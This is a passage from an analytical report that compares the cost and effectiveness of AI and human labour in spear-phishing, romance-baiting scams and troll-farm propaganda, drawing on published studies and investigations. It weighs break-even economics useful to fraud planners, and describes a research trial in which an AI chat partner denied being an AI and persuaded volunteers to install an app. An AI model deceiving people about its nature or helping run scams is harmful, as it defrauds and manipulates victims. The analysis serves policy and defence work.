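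These figures exclude the cost of building the software, which Heiding and colleagues estimated at $16,120, or 260 hours of an engineer's time. Compared with a human writer paid $10 an hour, AI saves $4.56 per click, so an attacker would need about 3,500 clicks, from roughly 35,000 emails, to recover that cost. The estimate dates from 2024, and coding agents have probably lowered the cost since.

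### When human writing earns more

Suppose an attacker has a fixed list of targets, such as the staff of one company, and can send each of them one email. Let V be the average value of a click to the attacker. With the Braunschweig click rates and a writer on $10 an hour, the expected profit per target is

AI: 0.10V − $0.03

H: 0.24V − $1.17

Human writing earns more once V exceeds about $8. The following table shows the profit from a list of 1,000 people.

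| Value of a click | AI | Human writer on $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $270 | −$450 |
| $8 | $770 | $750 |
| $20 | $1,960 | $3,630 |

The extra clicks are worth more than the writer's wages, even though each click costs 16 times as much. The threshold varies widely with the writer's skill and pay. It ranges from about $5 to $16 across the confidence interval for the human click rate, and rises to about $50 if a writer this good costs $60 an hour.

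An attacker with unlimited targets has no reason to pay a person for the extra clicks, since AI can get the same number by writing to more people. An attacker who can tell which targets are valuable might have a person write to the few whose clicks are worth more than $8 and use AI for everyone else, whom Herley's targeted attacker had to ignore.

Nobody has good data on what a click is worth. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful theft brings in $136, an industry estimate. For the share of clicks that lead to a theft, they use low, medium and high conversion rates from legitimate online marketing of 0.6, 2.35 and 7.9 per cent, which make a click worth $0.82, $3.20 or $10.74. With a $10 writer and the Braunschweig click rates, human writing would be more profitable only if a click were worth $10.74.

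Under the same assumptions, at the medium rate, a successful theft must yield about $13 for an AI email to break even and $207 for a human-written one. An average theft of $136 would therefore make the AI email profitable but not the human-written one, so attackers could now profit from sending personal emails to people who were not worth the expense before.

The marketing figures may be very inaccurate. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that an organisation sent to its staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.47 per cent of them and, where the exercise asked for login details, submitted them in 2.99 per cent of cases. If those exercises drew clicks at the same rate as the rest, about a quarter of clicks led to someone submitting login details. A real attacker would still have to turn a stolen password into money, and phishing-resistant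 login can make the password useless.

An attacker breaking into an organisation may need only one person to click. If recipients act independently, the attacker needs 29 AI emails, costing $0.87 in total, or 11 human ones, which take 77 minutes to write, for a 95 per cent chance of at least one click. Both campaigns are cheap, but the AI one is more likely to be reported because it reaches more people. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, staff reported 5.62 per cent of the emails. At that rate, the chance of at least one report is 81 per cent for the AI campaign and 47 per cent for the human one.

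### An experiment in which AI matched human experts

Heiding and colleagues found that fully automated AI phishing emails and an email written by human experts each got clicks from 54 per cent of their recipients. The rate was 12 per cent for a generic control email and 56 per cent when a person checked and sometimes corrected the AI's work. They sent the emails to 101 volunteers, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the AI versions and GPT-4o to research the recipients.

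Recruitment probably explains much of the difference between 54 per cent here and 10 per cent at Braunschweig. The volunteers had responded to flyers and mailing lists at universities, for a $5 gift card or donation. They expected "targeted marketing emails", whereas the Braunschweig staff expected phishing. They had also given the researchers their affiliation and field of work, which made them easier to identify online. Even the control email had about three times the click rate of the generic emails at Braunschweig. This suggests that the volunteers were more willing to click on anything, although only three people clicked on the control email.

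Heiding's study also compared AI with a weaker human effort. The Braunschweig researcher wrote a separate email for each target, but Heiding's experts wrote a single invitation to join a research project and sent it to their whole group, changing only the name. So AI emails tailored to individuals did as well as one good email aimed at a narrow audience of students and researchers. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the shared email would probably fail with a more varied group. A formatting mistake may also have helped the shared email by turning much of its text into a link for 11 of the 24 recipients. Eight of those 11 clicked, compared with five of the other 13.

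With about 25 people per group, the study was too small to show that AI and human experts were equally good. The true difference could be as much as 28 percentage points in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a human lead of 14 points, like the one at Braunschweig.

Heiding and colleagues used leading hosted models from 2024, while Czybik and colleagues chose small models that an attacker could run privately. In a small trial by Czybik and colleagues, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the small models.

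Heiding's results also suggest that human review adds little. Researching and writing an email by hand took an average of 34 minutes, based on only four targets. Reviewing an AI email took 2 minutes 41 seconds according to the paper's text, or 4 minutes 24 seconds according to its economic table. A reviewer was therefore 8 to 13 times as fast as a writer, and 71 per cent of the AI-written emails needed no changes. By the formula a × p > 1, a human-machine team is easily cheaper than human writers. But review raised the click rate by only two percentage points, which could be chance, so full automation was more profitable.

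### The claim of fiftyfold profits

Heiding and colleagues say that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. The claim first appeared in the original version of their study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). The closest match in that version's results compares profit per hour of the attacker's time, at the high conversion rate and a Russian wage of $5.47. The profit is $338.60 an hour with AI and $6.10 with human experts, a ratio of about 55.

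The 2026 revision kept the claim but replaced the Russian wage with a global average of $2.25. The same comparison now gives profits of $341.90 and $9.40, a ratio of 36. At the medium conversion rate, the ratio is 82 because the human profit is close to zero. At the low rate, human experts lose money, so the ratio is meaningless.

The large ratios come almost entirely from the time assigned to each email, which is one minute for AI and 30 for the experts. Profit per target is much closer, at $5.69 for AI and $4.69 for the experts with the revised wage and the high conversion rate. An attacker with a fixed list of targets would therefore make about 1.2 times as much with AI.

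Even the 30 minutes is questionable, because the email that achieved the 54 per cent was sent to the whole group. Dividing the 30 minutes among its 24 recipients would raise the experts' profit to about $277 an hour, and AI's advantage would again be about 1.2 times. That division is too generous to the experts if the attacker's targets have little in common, because the experts would need to write many different emails.

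Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out the work of turning a click into money. If each click required ten minutes of follow-up, the ratio of hourly profits would fall from 36 to about 7. A fiftyfold gain is possible only for an attacker who has many targets and almost no work to do after the click.

Heiding and colleagues also calculate how many targets a campaign needs to repay the cost of the software. On the revised figures, AI becomes profitable at 2,832 targets with the high conversion rate and 45,860 with the low one. They say AI beats human experts from about 5,000 targets, whatever the conversion rate. That was roughly right with the Russian wage, but the revised wage is lower, which makes the experts more competitive and raises the threshold to about 16,000 targets.

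### Whether newer models close the gap

If the click rate for AI-written emails at Braunschweig rose from 10 to 20 per cent, a human writer would be worth paying for only if a click was worth more than $28, up from $8. If the rate reached 24 per cent, a human writer would have no advantage, however much a click was worth.

AI's phishing emails have become more effective relative to those of human writers since 2023. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), 30 to 44 per cent of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails, while 69 to 79 per cent clicked on emails people wrote using a framework for deception. SecurityWeek reports that Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, found AI 31 per cent less effective than human experts in 2023 and 24 per cent more effective by March 2025.

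Hoxhunt's figures are weaker evidence than they look. Hoxhunt says in *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) that it switched from single prompts to AI agents between rounds, and that in 2023 4.2 per cent of people fell for the human-written emails and 2.9 per cent for the AI-written ones. The human figure had almost halved by the later round, according to Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025). An AI figure 24 per cent above that would be somewhat under 3 per cent, about the same as in 2023. AI may have overtaken the experts mainly because people had become better at spotting the experts' emails.

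A stronger model may not help much if the message is already good enough. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a thesis based on a phishing exercise at a professional services firm, found no significant difference between emails written by GPT-4o and those written by its smaller, cheaper version. Both sets of emails did better than earlier generic ones. More people completed the requested action when the email was tailored to the organisation than when it was tailored to the individual.

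*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that personal details help only if they are right. In the study, GPT-4o wrote emails tailored to 180 American workers at four levels of detail, from the name of their workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Each extra level raised the workers' rating of how convincing the email was by only 2.4 points out of 100, and raised the odds of their saying they would click by 28 per cent. Wrong or vague details made them suspicious. The workers knew that the emails were fake, so their answers may not match what they would do at work.

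In *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis from Milan, Maroni (2026) found that automated personalised emails got many more clicks than a generic one. However, recipients of the personalised emails had signed up through courses on cybersecurity and machine learning, while the university's IT department supplied the list for the generic email. Some of the difference in clicks may come from differences between the two groups.

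None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026 against skilled human writers on people who did not expect an email. Such a test would be hard to justify, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to rate emails instead of targeting them because of "substantial ethical concerns". Until someone runs one, an analyst can use a range of AI click rates, from the 10 per cent that small models achieved at Braunschweig to the human writer's 24 per cent. At $0.03 per email, a click would cost between $0.12 and $0.30.

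## Conversation scams: AI compared with scam-compound workers

In romance-baiting, also known as pig butchering, scam-compound workers carry on fake friendships and courtships by text, and the scam usually ends in a fake cryptocurrency investment. This takes far more labour per target than a phishing email, which only needs the recipient to click. Most of what is known about how AI might take over this work comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

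### How a compound divides the work

Gressel and colleagues call the three stages of the scam hook, line and sinker. In the hook stage, workers send opening messages in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number. They ask everyone who replies about their age, job, family and investing experience, and drop those who have little money, rarely answer or keep expressing doubts. In the line stage, they message the remaining targets every day for weeks or months, working from scripts. Once a target trusts the invented person, senior staff take over for the sinker stage. They persuade the victim to deposit money on a fake trading platform, often let the victim withdraw a small "profit", and then press for larger sums.

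ProPublica illustrated the junior role with the case of Fan, a 22-year-old from China whom a Cambodian syndicate held captive in 2021. He worked in a team of eight, each with ten phones. Fan spoke no German, so he wrote to Germans through translation software, and a woman on the staff recorded voice messages in English when a target wanted to hear one. When a victim began to deposit large sums, Fan gave the phone to his boss.

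Gressel and colleagues found that 87 per cent of staff in one scam-compound division in Myanmar, about 260 of roughly 300 people, worked on the hook and line stages, holding scripted text conversations. They mapped the division using floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by its personnel department. Other compounds may have a different balance. About 40 people in this division handled everything else, including extraction, management, money laundering and technical work. Insiders consistently said that syndicates trust only their most skilled people with extraction, because a mistake there can waste weeks of preparation. Even if a model could hold the conversations perfectly, the syndicate would therefore still need those 40 people.

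### What a captive worker costs

Gressel and colleagues report that insiders said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for hosted models. They gave no figures, but scattered prices from other sources make it possible to test the claim.

Compounds buy workers from recruiters and from one another. BusinessWorld's *Inside Southeast Asia’s scam compounds* (2026) describes a man whose recruiter sold him to a Cambodian compound for $5,000 in 2024. ProPublica found a 2022 advertisement offering a captive for $10,000.

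Operators pay workers much less than recruiters promise. NPR's *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* (2026) quotes a Ugandan man whose recruiters promised him $850 a month as a delivery driver. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) based *A Wicked Problem* (2026) mainly on interviews with 19 survivors. Most had received some wages, but none had received the full amount promised. Operators also have to pay for food, dormitories, guards and bribes. Survivors saw police officers collect money from compound managers, but not how much. The calculation here assumes that all these running costs, including any wages, total $15 a day.

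Spreading a $5,000 purchase price over a year adds $13.70 to the daily $15, for a total of about $29 a day. But the operator may get that money back. Survivors told OHCHR of exit "bills" of $3,000 to $4,500 and a ransom demand of $30,000. Fan's captors sold him twice, and the price of his freedom rose from $7,000 to $15,500. If the operator can resell or ransom a worker for the original price, the worker costs only $15 a day.

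The labour is this cheap because the workers are captives. Survivors described working 16 to 19 hours a day, and all of them had suffered or witnessed severe abuse.

Willing workers can cost about as little. Elizen, Santos and Sell priced the components of a small scam operation in *FunFoneFarm and the Off-the-Shelf Scam Economy*, written for a company that sells fraud detection. They listed the cost of hiring people to chat with targets as $480 a month, or $16 a day.

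### The price at which AI becomes cheaper

A scammer who sends 50 replies a day in each of 30 conversations sends 1,500 a day. A model does not remember earlier messages by itself, so for every reply the software has to send it the invented biography, a summary of the relationship and the latest messages. If that takes 4,000 tokens per reply, the software sends 6 million tokens a day. Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, so this would cost $18 a day. At $0.10 per million, the price of a small hosted model, it would cost $0.60. The replies are short, and generating them would add only about a dollar a day even at Sonnet's higher rate for generated text.

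| Who writes the 1,500 replies | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Captive worker, purchase price spread over a year | $29 |
| AI at $3 per million tokens | $18 |
| Hired worker | $16 |
| Captive worker, purchase price recovered | $15 |
| AI at $0.10 per million tokens | $0.60 |

At $3 per million tokens, AI costs less than a captive worker the operator cannot resell, but more than one the operator can resell. The insiders' claim was therefore plausible when they made it, in late 2024 and 2025. AI costs the same as a $15-a-day worker when the price is $2.50 per million tokens.

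Prices have since fallen well below that. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, conversation as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's would cost the equivalent of $0.05 to $0.17 per million tokens by December 2026, which is less than an operator would spend on a worker's food.

The workload in this example is heavy for one person, since 1,500 replies over a 16-hour day means one every 38 seconds. If a worker manages only 500, AI can match them for $6 a day at the old price, and the insiders' claim looks weaker. The example may also understate the cost of AI, because a realistic agent calls the model more than once per reply, for example to decide whether to restart a conversation that has gone quiet. Three calls of the same length would raise the two AI bills to $54 and $1.80. Captives would be clearly cheaper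 than AI at $54, but $1.80 would still be far below the cost of any worker.

Labour is a small expense compared with what the worker brings in. One Bangladeshi survivor had to sign an 18-month contract that required him to make $200,000 for the company, or about $365 a day. Workers may actually bring in less. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports that Vietnamese police charged 89 people in October 2026 over a romance-scam operation that had rented a hotel since June. Police put the sum stolen at nearly $2 million. If it all came in over about four months, each person brought in roughly $180 a day.

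Replacing a $29 worker with a $0.60 model would save 8 per cent of takings at the contract's target and 16 per cent at the Vietnamese rate. If AI took a fifth less money from the same victims, the operator would be better off keeping the workers. So how well AI wins people's trust should matter more to the operator than its price.

### A week-long trial of AI against people

Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each, for seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which denied being an AI if asked. The volunteers believed both were human. Both partners followed a seven-day plan adapted from scam playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

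On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46 per cent did so for the AI and 18 per cent for the person. They also gave the AI higher scores on a combined measure of trust, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time if they trusted both equally. Volunteers sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI, which one described as "almost addictive".

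Of the 22 volunteers, ten (46 per cent) complied with the AI and four (18 per cent) with the person, so the difference rests on very few people. Because every volunteer had both partners, the statistical test depends on how many complied with only one of them. If all four who complied with the person also complied with the AI, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. That rises to 7 per cent if one of the four complied only with the person, and to 18 per cent if none of the four complied with the AI. The person also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred the tool.

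The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and took part as one of their normal duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that these staff lacked a scammer's months of practice and the desperation of someone who faces a beating for missing a quota. Real workers would probably have done better. But the volunteers were probably more familiar with technology than a typical victim, and models have improved a lot since early 2025.

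Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The volunteers had agreed to keep talking, so the trial could not measure how many targets would have lost interest in the first few days, when many scams fail. Real scammers often court a target for months, and a model has more chances to contradict itself over that long a period.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one. Some had suspected it was an AI during the week because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses. Gressel and colleagues attribute the correct guesses to hindsight. But the volunteers had evidently noticed something, and a person who already suspects that strangers online may be machines might act on such signs sooner.

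The trial is too small and artificial to show that AI is two and a half times as persuasive as a scam worker. But on the figures above, AI only has to take at least 84 to 92 per cent as much money from the same victims to replace the workers. A model that outdid trained university staff in 2025 is unlikely to fall far short of that now.

### How compounds use AI

Syndicates have so far adopted AI mainly to make their workers more productive. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and copied out a translation, a more polished version of their own draft or a complete reply. Fewer than 35 per cent described more ambitious trials, such as having one worker use AI to answer several victims at once. There were reports of AI handling the opening messages, but none of AI running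 the whole trust-building stage alone.

*Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examined two software suites that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. The Associated Press and C4ADS, a non-profit that researches conflict and security, conducted the investigation together. The software had models including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude built in, and it could translate over 100 languages and send automatic replies on 15 messaging platforms. A role-play chatbot could supply specialist knowledge, which may have helped workers with little education pose as professionals.

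One of the products was mainly for monitoring workers. It took random screenshots of their computers, recorded their hours and used AI to report on their behaviour. It also tracked emotional shifts in victims' replies, probably to help managers judge whether workers were meeting their quotas. Supervisors are part of the cost of forced labour, so software like this makes forced labour cheaper too, and AI can therefore help preserve the system it might otherwise replace.

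AP's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) describes one worker's output. Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil from India to a compound in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. With AI-based software, he chatted with more than 100 people at a time and had four days to make each one fall in love. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month. That is over 1,600 a day, so most can't have received much more than an opening message.

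If AI lets a worker who costs $29 a day handle 100 conversations instead of 30, the daily labour cost per conversation falls from 97 cents to 29 cents. The model adds 2 cents at $0.10 per million tokens. This arrangement captures about 70 per cent of the saving from full automation and keeps a person who can notice when a reply makes no sense, so syndicates may see little reason to hurry to automate fully.

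Suppliers of such software are vulnerable in a way that a room full of workers is not. One of the two that Di Girolamo investigated closed in December 2025. It blamed hackers, although police pressure may have contributed. AP reports that OpenAI banned three accounts after journalists shared their findings. By then, buyers of the software had taken in tens of millions of dollars. Model providers rarely detect these scams from the conversations, which look like ordinary friendly chat, and the moderation filters that Gressel and colleagues tried did not recognise them.

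### Voice and video

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents Can Perform Common Scams* (2024), Fang, Bowman and Kang connected GPT-4o's voice mode to a web browser and had it attempt several common phone scams, such as talking a bank customer through a transfer. The system succeeded in 36 per cent of its attempts, at an average cost of $0.75 per success. The bank transfer, which took the most steps, cost $2.51.

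The researchers played the victims themselves and went along with the agent's requests, so the experiment measured whether the agent could carry out the steps, not whether it could persuade anyone. A real campaign would also have to pay for the calls that people hang up on. The $0.75 was not clearly cheap either. A hired worker on $480 a month who works 12 hours a day, 26 days a month, costs about $1.54 an hour, so the same money would buy almost half an hour of their time. Voice models have since become cheaper and better, so the comparison now favours AI more than these figures suggest.

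Scam operators still pay people well to appear on video. Most of the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 mentioned face-swapping software, which workers used for brief calls to "prove" their identity. Yet in October 2026 Le found an advertisement offering a model in Pakistan $4,000 to $5,000 a month, eight to ten times what the hired chat workers earn, for a shift from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian analyst who has studied thousands of scam job advertisements, says such posts recruit people to appear in video calls with victims. Either synthetic video still fails to convince some victims, or operators do not trust it with the most lucrative ones.

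### Raids have changed staffing more than automation has

The UN human rights office estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scams. The total includes managers and people who joined willingly, though the office believes that recruiters deceived most of the workforce about the work or the conditions. According to PBS, the UN migration agency has seen victims from over 80 countries and says that the region's compounds could be holding hundreds of thousands of trafficked workers. Neither figure is evidence that AI has replaced the compounds' workers.

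Cambodia began a crackdown in July 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it had no scam compounds left. Amnesty International had counted 86 that April, up from 53 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). Authorities had intervened at only 24 of the 86, according to AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026). In Myanmar, satellite images show at least 25 new compounds since a crackdown in autumn 2025. More sites may not mean more workers, because Amnesty also found signs that large compounds were splitting into smaller operations, some in residential areas.

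Le reports that recruits increasingly apply by choice, out of desperation or for the pay, and that experienced managers post CVs listing their languages and the size of the teams they have run. The crackdown also left thousands of workers stranded without money or papers, and some are considering a return to the trade. An anti-scam investigator in Vietnam told Le that a 15-person operation there would cost under $4,000 to start, which is less than the price of one captive in 2024.

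Raids can make AI more or less competitive with scam-compound workers. An operator who expects to lose a captive after three months instead of a year has to recover the $5,000 purchase price faster, at $55 a day instead of $14. That favours software, which needs no guards or dormitories and isn't lost when police free captives. But operators don't have to buy stranded or voluntary workers, so a raid that releases people without getting them home can reduce the cost of hiring the next team.

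AI may still be keeping recruitment lower than it would otherwise be. Outsiders couldn't see this, because a syndicate that doubles its conversations without doubling its staff doesn't vacate any buildings. The continuing advertisements show only that operators still find people worth paying for.

### Why scammers tell implausible stories

Successful conversations cost very little compared with what they bring in. ProPublica obtained the messages between a Californian accountant and "Jessica", who claimed to be a private banker. The messages ran to 129,000 words over several months, and the accountant deposited about $108,000 within four weeks of the first one from Jessica. If the average message was 15 words long and Jessica sent half of them, a model in her place would have written about 4,300 replies. With 4,000 tokens of context for each, the replies would cost $52 at the 2025 price and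 $1.72 at $0.10 per million tokens. Most of the spending would go on conversations that lead to nothing, because there are so many more of them.

*Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argues that scammers save labour by telling a story most people recognise as a scam. A person has to deal with every reply, and the absurd story discourages people who would have become suspicious later, after taking up hours of the scammer's time.

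In a simplified form of the argument, a scammer contacts N people, of whom a share d would eventually pay. A share t of these potential payers reply, as does a share f of everyone else. Each payer brings in G, after the cost of the conversation with them, and each conversation that goes nowhere costs C. The profit is

N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

A more plausible story raises both t and f. When potential payers are rare, even a small rise in f leads to many wasted conversations.

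In a hypothetical scam, a million people receive a message, and 100 of them would eventually pay $2,000 each if they replied. A plausible story gets replies from 70 of those 100 people and from about 10,000 other people. An implausible story gets replies from 30 of those 100 people and from only 100 other people.

| Cost of a wasted conversation | Profit from the plausible story | Profit from the implausible story |
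|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$60,000 | $58,000 |
| $8 | $60,000 | $59,200 |
| $0.50 | $135,000 | $59,950 |

With human labour at $20 per wasted conversation, the scammer needs the absurd story to make any profit. Once the cost falls below about $8, the plausible story is more profitable. At $0.50, the plausible story more than doubles the profit and raises the number of victims from 30 to 70. Scepticism used to protect the additional 40 by making them a poor use of a scammer's time. Users would also lose a helpful warning sign if scammers no longer had a reason to sound ridiculous.

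For the same reason, romance-baiting workers drop targets who keep expressing doubts. At $0.10 per million tokens, each of the 30 conversations in the earlier example costs 2 cents a day. An operator could spend about $7 to keep talking to a sceptic for a year, waiting for an illness, a divorce or another event that makes the person easier to deceive. Scambaiters, who deliberately waste scammers' time, would also do less damage if conversations cost almost nothing.

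Inputs other than labour would then limit the scam. In the price list that Elizen and colleagues compiled, 25 rented virtual phones cost $1,200 a month, or $48 each. If each phone supports 30 conversations, the phone costs $1.60 a month per conversation, compared with $0.60 for the model. Replacing hired chat workers with free software would cut the operation's monthly bill of $2,970 by only 16 per cent. Talking to 10,000 uninterested people instead of 100 also gives many more people a chance to report the account.

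The senior staff who extract the money would be another bottleneck. If AI brought them three times as many trusting victims, a syndicate would have to train more senior staff, let AI try to extract the money, or pursue only the richest victims. Controls on payments would also matter more, because payment is the one stage that cheaper conversation does not make easier.

### Whether governments would still act

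Much of the pressure on the syndicates comes from governments whose citizens are inside the compounds. Ling Li, one of Gressel's co-authors, fears that this pressure would weaken if AI replaced the captives, because governments and charities may withdraw once their own people are less at risk of being trafficked (Ang, 2025, *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes*). Police would also lose informants, because former workers are the main outsiders who know how a compound operates. Gressel and colleagues' research depended on 115 low-level workers who were willing to talk.

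Recent events give some support to the first concern. Thailand, Cambodia and Myanmar came under pressure after traffickers kidnapped the Chinese actor Wang Xing in January 2025. That August, a young South Korean man was found dead after torture linked to a Cambodian compound, and in November South Korea imposed its largest-ever package of sanctions on people and organisations connected to the scams. It seems unlikely that scams run by chatbots would provoke the same response.

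Countries whose citizens lose money to scams have a separate reason to act. The US Federal Trade Commission estimates that fraud cost Americans nearly $200 billion in 2024, according to AP, and the US government has set up a strike force against scam centres. It would still have this reason to act if AI replaced the workers, and the reason might grow stronger if losses rose. Countries whose citizens work in the compounds but make up few of the victims are the most likely to lose interest. Their cooperation is useful because they can interview returning workers and arrest recruiters.

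Stephanie Baroud, an analyst at Interpol, doubts that the trafficking would stop. She told Ang that criminal networks would use their established routes for other purposes. If she is right, governments would still have captives to rescue, but might no longer find them working on scams that target their citizens.

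## Online propaganda: AI compared with troll farms

Unlike scammers, who can count payments, propagandists rarely find out whether they have changed anyone's mind, so they count posts, comments and views instead. Most comparisons between AI and troll farms use the same measures. AI is now far cheaper per post, but whether it is also cheaper per person persuaded depends mostly on who sees the posts. Getting posts in front of people can cost much more than writing them.

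### What a human-written post costs

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser collects the few published figures on Russian trolls' pay and output. Job adverts from the Internet Research Agency in 2014 and 2015 offered the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour. In 2022 Cyber Front Z offered $1.41 to $2.78. Its quota of 200 comments per shift works out to 20 to 25 an hour, whereas Internet Research Agency staff who ran Twitter accounts had to post only five or six times an hour. From these extremes, Musser calculated that a post cost between $0.06 and $1.91, with a mean of $0.44.

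Cyber Front Z paid about 7 to 11 cents per comment, based on its own wages and quota. The Internet Research Agency paid about 72 to 87 cents per tweet, based on its average wage in 2014. The mean therefore doesn't represent either organisation. Running a believable account probably takes more work than commenting under other people's posts, so an analyst should use the figure for the kind of posting in question.

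People who can write for foreign readers may cost more. Explainer's *The Return of the "Doppelganger"* quotes a participant in Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitates real news sites. The participant said that, for part-time work, translators earned 80,000 roubles a month (about $890 at 90 roubles to the dollar) and writers earned 100,000 to 120,000 (about $1,100 to $1,300).

### Musser's results at current prices

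Musser's average estimate was that a model would break even with human writers if about 25 per cent of its output was usable, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 12 to 51 per cent. A reliable model could cut writing costs by up to 70 per cent. If 75 per cent of drafts were usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser estimated from Twitter's published data that campaigns linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each exceeded that size, with at least 15 million tweets, although some were already heavily automated.

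Musser assumed that the model cost between $0.0006 and $0.024 per post. As in a conversation scam, the software has to send the model some context for each reply. If that takes 1,000 tokens, each draft costs about $0.003 with a leading model at the early 2025 price of $3 per million tokens, or $0.0001 with a small hosted model at $0.10 per million. The following table recalculates Musser's averages at these prices. The middle two rows assume that 75 per cent of drafts are usable.

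| | Musser's 2023 prices | $0.003 per draft | $0.0001 per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even usable-output rate | 25% | 21% | 20% |
| Cost per usable post, with review | $0.13 | $0.12 | $0.12 |
| Saving on 10 million posts | $3.1 million | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Model's charge for 10 million drafts | $123,000 | $30,000 | $1,000 |

The main results hardly change, because reviewers' wages made up most of the team's costs even in 2023. But AI now has a clearer advantage over the cheapest trolls. Suppose a comment costs 9 cents to write by hand and a reviewer works six times as fast as a writer. At the newer prices, AI breaks even if 17 to 20 per cent of its drafts are usable, compared with 43 per cent at Musser's highest model price.

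Propagandists also have less reason to review every post than they once did. In 2023, Musser thought that only campaigns meant to distract people could skip review, but models have since become much better writers. Reviewing every draft for 10 million usable posts costs about $1.2 million. A propagandist who trusted the model enough to read only one draft in ten would save over $1 million of that, about a third of what switching from human writers to AI already saves.

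Musser's conclusion that governments have little reason to train their own propaganda models still holds. A government that spent $4.6 million to train a model from scratch, instead of $600 to adapt an open-weight one, would need to generate about 410 million posts to recover the difference. The Chinese government may fabricate around 448 million comments a year, according to an estimate Musser cites, but many separate officials write them, and none would write enough to recover the cost. Free models have improved since Musser's analysis, which makes the investment harder to justify.

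Comparing costs per post also leaves out quality. Trolls who write in a foreign language often give themselves away. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute whose website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the coalition's usual nickname, and a machine translator had apparently left the word untranslated. The same operators used ChatGPT for their social media posts and told it to remove any sign that they were Russian.

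### Where the rest of the money goes

Musser estimated only the cost of writing, which the few public budgets suggest is a small part of the total. Mother Jones' *Russian Journalists Just Published a Bombshell Investigation About a Kremlin-Linked "Troll Factory"* (2017) summarises an investigation by the Russian outlet RBC into the Internet Research Agency's American department. The department spent about $1 million a year on salaries and published just over 1,000 items a week at the height of the 2016 US election campaign. Even at that pace all year, each item would have cost $19 in wages, ten times Musser's highest estimate for a post.

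The lowest-paid staff earned about $960 a month, plus bonuses that depended on how the online communities they targeted reacted. At $960 a month, $1 million would employ 87 people for a year, and each would have published about a dozen items a week. RBC's count of items may leave out comments, and some items were probably more elaborate than a tweet. Even so, the staff must have spent much of their time on other work, such as building up the 118 accounts and pages that RBC linked to the operation. The department reached 20 to 30 million people in September 2016, at less than half a cent in wages per person.

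Advertising can cost more than everything else. The EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor, in 2023 for its part in Doppelganger. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimates that after the sanctions the agency paid Meta at least $338,000 for adverts in the EU, which got about 123,000 clicks, or $2.75 per click. The estimate is based on the agency's leaked files and more than 8,000 adverts that researchers had already detected. Even at $1.91 each, the text of 8,000 adverts would have cost about $15,000, less than a twentieth of what the agency paid to show them.

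The same contractor had already automated most of its commenting. VSquare, an investigative outlet, found a leaked report in which the agency claimed to have posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. Its records list eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator". Without automation, each commentator would have had to write about 35,000 comments a day. The agency may have exaggerated to impress its clients, but any real total close to this must have come from software that posted the same text many times. At Musser's mean price, hiring people to write that many comments would have cost $15 million, which the agency never spent and so can't save by using AI. But AI can make each comment different, which makes the campaign harder for platforms to detect.

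Some plans include work that no language model can do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how a user whom OpenAI linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for interference in African politics. The proposals included recruiting local agents and organising large events. The most ambitious project had an annual budget of up to $600,000.

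### A Russian-backed site before and after AI

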